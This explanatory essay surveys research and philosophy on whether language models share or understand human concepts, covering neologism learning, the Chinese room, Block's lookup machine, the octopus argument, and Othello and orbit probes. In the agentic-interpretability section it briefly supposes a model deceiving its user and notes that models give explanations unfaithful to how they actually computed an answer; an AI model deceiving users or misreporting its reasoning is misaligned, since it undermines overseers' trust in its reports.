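In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for a newer small model, Gemma 3 4B, and asked it what they meant. The training had shown the model examples of each behaviour but no description of it. Even so, the model described a word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", and compared such an answer to a digital shrug.

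To check a description, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved from normal (0 per cent) to that of the training examples (100 per cent):

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
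| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack" and gave a made-up etymology, in which the original word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" still cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word.

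Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that makes little sense to people. Some are less mysterious given how training began. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and the synonyms Gemma produced for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma produced "unique", "tiny" and "solitary". These synonyms may partly reflect the starting word rather than what training added. "Lack" is harder to explain this way. "Record", another odd word Gemma produced for one-sentence answers, did not make answers shorter.

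A Gemini model wrote the long descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they were not purely Gemma's own account either. Those answers sometimes displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. In the case of "like", the researchers suspect that Gemini simply based its description on how often Gemma used the word.

Almost all of these concepts already had English names. The closest to a real machine concept was the set of answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer, since people could not easily say what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67 per cent of the time when the prompt used the new word and 28 per cent when it gave five examples instead. This shows that the word controls the model's output, but the experiment did not test whether any person had learned what the word meant.

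### Whether better models will share our concepts

New words would matter less if models came to share human concepts as they improved, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that they will. They point to adversarial examples, and expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems become superhuman. However, superhuman ability does not necessarily require different concepts. In chess, for example, a stronger player may have the same concepts as a weaker one and calculate further ahead.

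In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a more precise form of the hope of convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. To test it, researchers take captioned pictures and use a vision model's activations to find the ten pictures closest to each one. They do the same for the captions with a language model, then count how many of the ten neighbours match. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had more matches with vision models.

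*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with many more pictures. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their neighbours among 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million. With so many pictures to choose from, the vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, kept much more of their agreement. Recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests also agreed with vision models less than expected from the earlier trend. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

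Other researchers disagree about how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise simply because a network is larger. After correcting for this, they found that most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about close neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also increasingly agree on which items link the whole collection together, though much less on exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove a trend, which leaves overall convergence an open question.

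Even if machines agreed with one another completely, they might not agree with people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 language models with people. The researchers asked each model 35,000 questions, such as whether a banjo or a car is more like a lion. They used the answers to build a map of 128 concepts and compared it with a map based on human judgements. Larger models tended to match people better (a correlation of 0.45), but size added little once the researchers had accounted for other factors, above all whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower test scores.

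*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) similarly reports that larger models came closer to people on aspects of meaning related to time and perception, but that size helped less with emotion, agency and social inference. The evidence gives little reason to expect that scale alone will make machine concepts familiar.

### Longer descriptions and complete maps

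Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may always be able to describe machine concepts with existing words, but they think the descriptions would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", we could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but their paper's title makes the stronger claim that we can't understand AI without them. A loan officer can understand "short of money or recently moved" without a name for that group, though a name would save time for anyone who mentions it often.

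In the experiments so far, ordinary words have worked about as well as invented ones. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained new words for short answers and for answers suited to children, using the model Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. On the same 0-to-100 scale, the word for short answers scored 95.5 per cent and a plain English instruction 94.8. For children's answers, the new word scored 69.2 per cent and the instruction 85.7. Part of the method's appeal is that new words can be combined, but when a request contained both, the score for children's answers fell to 23.4 per cent.

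These tests favour English because another model wrote the training examples by following the same English instructions. A fairer test would start from something the machine does and compare a new word with the best description people can write. In a language-teaching experiment in *Concept Tokens* (2026), putting a long description, a full set of definitions, in the prompt changed the model's behaviour more strongly than a new word did, but often made it fail to follow other instructions, such as asking a follow-up question.

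Other researchers would prefer a complete map of the network's circuits to any vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim object that such a map becomes impractical as networks grow, and that even a complete one may not explain much. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how the system works as a whole.

But a partial map can reveal things a new word can't. For example, a word trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums could not have revealed the two parallel paths that tracing found, because the model would give the same answers if it carried the 1. Researchers who want to name a pattern inside a network still have to look inside to check whether the word matches it.

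### What a name gives a person

People can learn a name without learning the concept behind it. In Quine's example, a linguist hears the word "gavagai" but can't be sure what it means. Names can still affect how people sort things. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) showed students unfamiliar shapes that fell into two visually distinct groups. Some students heard a nonsense name, "talp" or "gek", with each shape, while others heard a burst of noise. The students then arranged a set of shapes on a screen by similarity. The average correlation between two students' arrangements was 0.20 among those who heard the names and 0.12 among those who heard the noise. In a second experiment, with shapes based on circles and squares, the figures were 0.35 and 0.27.

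So a name can help people form similar categories even when it has no meaning of its own. But these students had seen many examples, and the groups were easy to tell apart without names. The experiment also measured how much people agreed with one another, and users could agree perfectly about "goodₘ" and all misunderstand Gemma. A name is most useful for keeping track of a concept while people learn it from examples, though the grandmasters made some progress with examples alone.

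### Learning through conversation

A model that can talk could also act as a teacher. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should actively help a person understand it during a conversation, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model would keep track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and the person would gradually form a more accurate picture of the model.

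Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk and tries to teach a concept called "super_chess_37". It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow, positional play, then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. It could also include similar positions where the concept does not apply, which the grandmaster study lacked. The researchers would test the player by asking for predictions about new positions and comparing these with what the system does.

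The correct answers come from running the system and not from its explanations, which matters because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, models often can't correctly explain their own behavior. A model may handle long documents badly, for example, but be unable to warn the user. Conversation can help a person form a guess about the model, but the person still has to test that guess on cases the conversation did not cover.

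The proposal is hard to evaluate because every conversation goes differently. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the interpretation depends on which questions a user asks, so other researchers cannot easily reproduce it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for people to check, and that language models stand in for human learners while researchers develop the method. The summary would help, but testing on language models could mislead researchers, since explanations seemed to help Hong and Roth's model judges far more than their human volunteers.

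Kim and colleagues also concede that conversation is the wrong tool for a model that may be deceiving its user, and that examining the model's internals is safer when the stakes are high. They suggest combining the two, as neurosurgeons do when they talk to an awake patient during brain surgery. Researchers would alter a model's activations while it explained what was happening, and look for contradictions. The concept-injection experiments were a simple version of this.

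## The Chinese room and whether a system understands what it says

Kim and colleagues imagined an AlphaZero that could talk. Most people who took a chess lesson from it would probably say it understood chess. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, however well it answers questions. The dispute he started continues, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether language models understand language.

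### The person in the room

Searle aimed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it will infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He didn't object to weak AI, the view that computers are just useful tools for studying the mind.

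Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call some of the sheets a story, others questions, and the sheets he hands back answers. He also answers questions about stories in English. Eventually, to the people outside, his answers in both languages look as good as a native speaker's. But he understands only the English stories.

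The argument needs four premises:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could run any program for answering questions in Chinese by following its rules.
2. That person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. If the person does not understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the room lacks.

It follows that no computer understands Chinese merely because it runs a program. Searle did not spell out premise 3 when he first described the room, but his argument depends on it, and most of his critics attack it. He still believed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too.

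The argument also applies to today's language models, because their computation consists of simple arithmetic that a person could do by hand. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has more than 100 billion weights, so at one multiplication a second the person would need over 3,000 years to produce one word. Daniel Dennett objected that anything so slow could not count as intelligent, since intelligence includes coping with the world quickly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that Tim Maudlin disagreed, and adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

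### Whether something else in the room understands

According to the systems reply, premise 3 is false because the person is only one component of the system, like the processor in a computer. On this view, the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, yet he still would not know that a certain Chinese word refers to hamburgers. He argued that the system could not understand Chinese if he did not, because it would be just a part of him.

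This last step is weak, because a part of someone can do things that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, when parts of our brains solve equations that most of us could not solve ourselves. David Cole added a reason to think that any understanding in the room would not be Searle's. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the reply will not describe Searle's height or his breakfast. A second program might answer in Korean, with different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. There would then seem to be two speakers, neither of them Searle. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. If it is right, we cannot tell from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether the program has created someone who speaks it.

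Searle thought the systems reply begged the question. The only reason to suppose that something else in the room understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and he had designed the room to show that good answers are not enough. This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to know that the system understands. But Searle was trying to prove that it doesn't, so he needed an argument for premise 3. He mainly remarked that it is hard to believe that a person and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese.

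Fewer critics reject the first two premises. In 1991 Jerry Fodor attacked premise 1, arguing that in a real computer each symbol directly causes the next, so a room with a person in between is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met. Larry Hauser suggested, contrary to premise 2, that the person might understand Chinese without being aware of it.

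### Robots and simulated brains

Defenders of the robot reply accept that the room understands nothing but deny premise 4 for computers with the right connections to the world. A computer in a robot body could see hamburgers, pick them up and learn what people call them. Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arm, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

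Fodor, who favoured the robot reply in 1980, answered that a signal passing through a man with a rulebook may be the wrong kind of connection. Its failure does not show that every connection would fail. Searle also correctly pointed out that the reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. People who accept the reply therefore agree with his conclusion but still expect some computers to understand.

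In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she follows a story. This challenges premise 3, because anyone who says that nothing in the system understands has to explain why the speaker does. Searle responded by imagining water pipes in place of the simulated nerves, with the man in the room opening and closing the valves. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

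The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this version depends on our sense that plumbing can't understand anything, and no longer on what Searle would notice about himself. Paul and Patricia Churchland doubted such intuitions. They compared the room to someone waving a magnet in the dark, who would be wrong to conclude from the lack of visible light that light is not an electromagnetic wave. They also pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does.

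Another case makes the change gradual. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle operates by radio from his room. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto talks as he always has. If he understands nothing at the end, he must have lost his understanding, suddenly or gradually, while still sincerely saying that he understood. Searle could accept this, but he would then have to explain what the lost causal power did, since Otto behaves the same without it.

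The Churchlands agreed with Searle about Schank's programs, which applied explicit rules to symbols. They thought these programs used the wrong method, and that a network of simple units, which works more like a brain, might succeed. Language models are networks of this general kind, though they resemble brains only loosely.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a different machine that converses perfectly and understands nothing. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block wanted to show that a machine could reply sensibly to anything anyone might type without being intelligent.

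Only a finite number of conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers who list all of them in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
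3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Block said that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks brilliant until someone finds out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

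So two systems could give the same replies to everything anyone might type, yet only one might be intelligent, because they produce the replies in different ways. Block's argument rules out only one way of producing replies, and he did not require a machine to work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he said, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked on different principles.

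The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumed that about 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. If they answer that an intelligent system can't rely on an impossibly large table, they have accepted his point that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

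Block's table could cover conversations of any fixed length, not just an hour, but it must have some limit. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that Searle's room must be able to answer questions such as "What is 7,823 plus 4,567?" for any numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook cannot list all the answers and must contain a method. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 100 million entries. The method that schoolchildren learn needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it also works for numbers outside the table.

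Searle's and Block's thought experiments both involve perfect conversation without understanding, but Block was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. Searle claims that no program is enough for understanding, while Block claims that one kind of program is not enough for intelligence. Someone who accepts only Block's claim has to find out what kind of program a language model is.

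A language model with 100 billion weights can't be a pure lookup table, because it can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It may still look some things up, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with the last digits of a sum. But OpenAI's model couldn't have copied its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because nobody had written one down. Block admitted that he couldn't say exactly what his lookup-table machine lacked. He called it a kind of "richness" in the processing, and suggested that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. A world model is an internal representation of how some domain is arranged and changes, and evidence that a system has one would be evidence of something like this richness.

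### An octopus that learns from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) ask what a system could learn from text rather than what the system is like inside. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and communicative intents. A communicative intent is something a speaker wants to achieve by using an expression. Understanding "Open the window!" means working out from those words that the speaker wants a window opened. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because communicative intents concern things outside language.

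In their story, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander, B, will reply to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it writes "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say when A talked about similar things. A takes this as a real reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help, and Bender and Koller say it would fail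 the Turing test at this point.

Bender and Koller argue that the octopus's evidence is too poor for it to learn what the words mean. Their argument is not about whether a program can have a mind, since the octopus already has one. They also expect a sufficiently demanding conversation to reveal that the octopus does not understand, whereas Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect. Giving the octopus a view of the islands would remove its handicap, but Searle held that adding a camera would not produce understanding. Bender and Koller cite the Chinese room with approval, but a reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

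Their prediction about behaviour has not held up. When they put the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They also often work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time, which suggests that there was nothing better to praise.

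Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus had overheard no advice about bears, whereas the internet is full of it. In 2020 they accepted that a system might seem to understand for a while, but they thought it would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to talk about. This assumes that a system that has not learned meaning can only memorise, when it might instead learn general regularities from text.

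They also considered systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They wrote that if such systems came to translate as well as others, this would seem to contradict their view, but that it might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Given this reply, it is hard to see what behaviour could be evidence against their view. Their argument then rests on the claim that meaning requires a link between words and something other than words.

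### Where the link to the world might come from

One reply is that relations among words can supply meaning by themselves. A system's state might represent kiwis because of its connections to states for "bird" and "flightless". The octopus could learn in this way that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and contain something to drink.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad challenged this view with what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes shows that two communities could draw all the same inferences with the word "water" and still talk about different things. Relations among words therefore can't determine on their own what a word is about, though they are probably part of understanding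 it, because someone who could infer nothing from "coconut" would hardly understand the word.

Another reply is that a model's words get their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants wandering in the sand happen to trace it. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to a friend after reading a one-line article, which is all he knows about Peano. The article was wrong, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this is because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

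People often rely on their community in this way. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when she says "beech", because she relies on experts to settle which trees those are. A model may be in Luke's position when it writes "Peano" after training on the same article. The history of the text it learned from connects that text to the world, whether or not the model has access to that history.

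Mandelkern and Linzen say they have not shown that models belong to a linguistic community. They also ask whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to things. Bender and Koller's octopus might refer to coconuts without being able to pick one out. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so successful reference is little evidence of understanding.

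Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this reply because they think words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. They argue that models have no such intentions and that deferring to a community cannot take their place. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same stuff as everyone else. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can't be very demanding, because small children use names successfully long before they can think about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model has even this modest kind of intention.

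Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's output even if that output means nothing. People similarly learn a tree's age from its rings, which nobody intended as a message.

### Feedback, pictures and computers

The octopus learned only by predicting text, but developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this can connect a model's internal states to the world. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Raters prefer the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital, so that fact helps to shape the model. But the connection depends on what the raters believe, and if they thought the capital was Sydney, training would reward the wrong answer.

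Coelho Mollo and Millière add that this would solve only the problem of reference, and that they do not claim models understand anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that models may have a derivative form of reference that comes from human language.

Many current models also learn from pictures. In one common method, a network learns to tell whether an image and a caption belong together, which gives matching images and captions similar activations. Bender and Koller imagined a system trained on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They said it would be unfair to expect this system to answer how many dogs in a picture were jumping, because nothing in its training linked the word "dog" to dogs. Captions provide that link, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system could conceivably learn some meaning from such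 data.

Models that operate computers have another kind of link between words and what they refer to. A model told to rename a file can do so and then see the new name on the screen. If its training rewards success, it learns partly from the connection between the word "rename" and the act. Bender and Koller include bank accounts and computer file systems among the things speakers can talk about. For words about files, these models are more like the islanders than the octopus. But most have learned about coconuts only from pictures and other people's descriptions.

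The octopus argument, as Bender and Koller stated it, therefore no longer applies to the leading models, because these models learn from more than text. Learning from more than text doesn't show that they understand, however. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and a system that matches images to captions could be learning only which images and words tend to appear together. The philosopher Cheryl Chen sets a higher standard in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* She expects someone who says "It's raining" to know how rain feels and perhaps the annoyance of having forgotten an umbrella, and she thinks ChatGPT is not embedded in the world as genuine understanding requires.

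Searle said that his Chinese room argument applied just as well to SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote in 1968 that moved virtual blocks around when someone typed an instruction.

### Understanding and consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper discusses understanding and intentionality, the property of being about something. He later tied both to consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a mental state is about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious, whereas a written sentence is about something only because someone interprets it. Terry Horgan also thinks that genuine intentionality requires conscious experience. Harnad holds that even a robot whose words connect to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. If they are right, a model without consciousness understands nothing, even if it is very capable.

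Dennett thinks Searle confuses meaning something with being aware of meaning it. Fred Dretske held that a state has content because, through learning or natural selection, it came to carry information that the system uses. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, but his account could allow a machine that learns in the right way to have beliefs, whether or not it was conscious of them. The way we ordinarily talk also gives some support to separating meaning from awareness, since we say that toddlers and dogs understand certain words without first settling what their experience is like.

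Suppose someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers 12, but has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what she understood, she misunderstood the question and still gave the right answer. It seems more natural to say that she understood it and had a strange experience.

Consciousness is not enough for understanding, since the man in the Chinese room is conscious and understands no Chinese. The feeling of understanding isn't enough either, since Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far more confidence than accuracy from GPT-4's explanations. Neither case shows that understanding is possible without experience. Someone who thinks it impossible can say that words mean something only to a being for whom things can matter. But then no conversation could reveal whether a system understood, because a being that behaved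 exactly like a person and had no experience would pass every test we give one another.

### A correct answer with a good explanation

Suppose a language model reads Schank's story, says that the man did not eat the hamburger, and explains that people who storm out without paying have usually refused the food.

| Position | What follows about the model |
|---|---|
| Searle | Running its program does not make it understand the story, and better answers would not change this |
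| Systems reply | The running system may understand, and the explanation is some evidence that it does |
| Robot reply | It may understand if its words have the right connections to things such as food |
| Block | The answer and the explanation do not settle the matter without knowledge of how the model produced them |
| Bender and Koller | If it learned from text alone, the reader is supplying the meaning; if it also learned from pictures or interaction, it may have learned some |
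| Mandelkern and Linzen | Its word "hamburger" may refer to hamburgers, whether or not the model understands the story |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Its words mean nothing, though a reader can still learn from them |
| Dennett | It understands if treating it as a believer, as the intentional stance does, predicts its behaviour well over a wide range of cases |

A system's explanation of its answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a sum by correctly describing how to carry the 1, but it had added the numbers in another way. Block's machine would explain its answers just as well, because its programmers would have stored the explanations along with the answers.

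No test a user could run would change the verdict of Searle or of Hattiangadi and Schoubye. But someone who takes Block's view can change the story so that the man storms out with the hamburger in his hand, and see whether the model's answer changes. If she has access to the network, she can also check whether the model uses the same internal representation of the man and his meal to answer the question and to explain the answer.

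## Testing whether a model understands: a board game, orbits and definitions

One person might change the story about the hamburger to test what a model can do, while another looks inside the model for its representation of the man and his meal. They could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite verdicts about whether the model understands. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, try to prevent such disputes by asking people to say first what they mean by "understand". Three experiments, on a board game, on planets and on definitions, show how much the verdict depends on that meaning.

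### A system, a target and a relation

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The question "Does AI understand physics?" is incomplete until someone specifies both. The system might be language models in general, one particular model, that model with a search engine, or the model together with the person writing its prompts. The target might be how far a dropped stone falls, or the law of gravity.

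We also need to specify what relation counts as understanding. On an ability-based account, understanding means performing well on the right range of tasks. On a model-based account, it means having the right internal representations or procedures, such as a world model. People who hold either account can add a requirement about the system's history, for instance that its notion of a strawberry must come from contact with real strawberries or pictures of them. They can also require conscious experience.

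Chen and colleagues compare two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of real measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76 per cent. The first program understands falling objects better if understanding just means scoring well on tests, but if scores are only evidence of something inside a program, there is a stronger case for the second, because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

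The scores would change if the test included times that are not in the table. For a fall of 3.5 seconds, the formula gives about 60 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. So an ability-based account can also favour the formula.

Chen and colleagues do not say which account is right. They recommend naming S, T and the relation, checking whether the evidence fits them, and narrowing the claim if it doesn't. These steps are mostly routine, but they change how several well-known results about AI are interpreted.

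### A network that keeps track of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc that Black placed three moves ago may now be white, so you can't read who holds which square directly from a list of moves.

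Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned from such lists alone. Li and colleagues, who built it in 2023, trained it only to predict the next move and never showed it a board or told it the rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a test in which Li's team withheld from training every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still chose legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorised.

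Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes did badly. More complicated ones were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, but this did not prove that the network itself represented the board. A probe could also find jet streams in the numbers inside a climate model, although nothing in the model stands for a jet stream.

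Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by changing the labels. The network turned out to describe squares from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". With these labels, simple probes could read the whole board almost perfectly. Such a probe only calculates

w · x + b

where *x* is the activation, *w* a direction the probe has learned and *b* a constant, and checks how high the result is. It is too simple to work out the position for itself, so the network must have done most of the work.

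Both teams also altered the internal board, for example by changing the colour of a disc in the activations while keeping the list of moves the same. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is the strongest evidence in the case. Chen and colleagues point out that we might hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law if it is somehow encoded in their brain but they keep misapplying it. Othello-GPT's predictions, however, depend on its internal board.

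On a model-based account, then, Othello-GPT has a good claim to understand the position on the board. Whether it understands Othello as a contest is a separate question. A version trained on random legal games was sensitive only to the squares that made a move legal, while one trained on championship games was also sensitive to distant squares, as a strong player would be.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) doubt that such networks grasp even the position. They trained several networks on 20 million Othello games, assigned each position a 0 or a 1 at random, and trained each network a little further on 100 examples. They then checked whether each network gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative,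 while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71.

The trained transformer was also worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspect that these networks recover only "enough of" the board to identify legal moves.

Another of their results suggests that this is too pessimistic. When the new task was to say whether Black or White had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one without that training. The network's knowledge of the board did carry over to a task related to the board. Random labels are a harsh test because nothing about a position determines whether its label is 0 or 1.

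### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

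A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted orbits very accurately. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay where it was.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses and positions instead, the same search found Newton's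 law every time.

In these simulations a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one, so the planet's mass, and therefore the force on it, cannot be worked out from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. The network then only had to learn how the force changes with distance, but it still failed to do so.

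A better objection is that the network could hardly discover a law about distance, because the way it received positions left it without accurate distances. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned only roughly which intervals lie near each other. The best simple reading of its symbols recovered 86 per cent of the variation in the real coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

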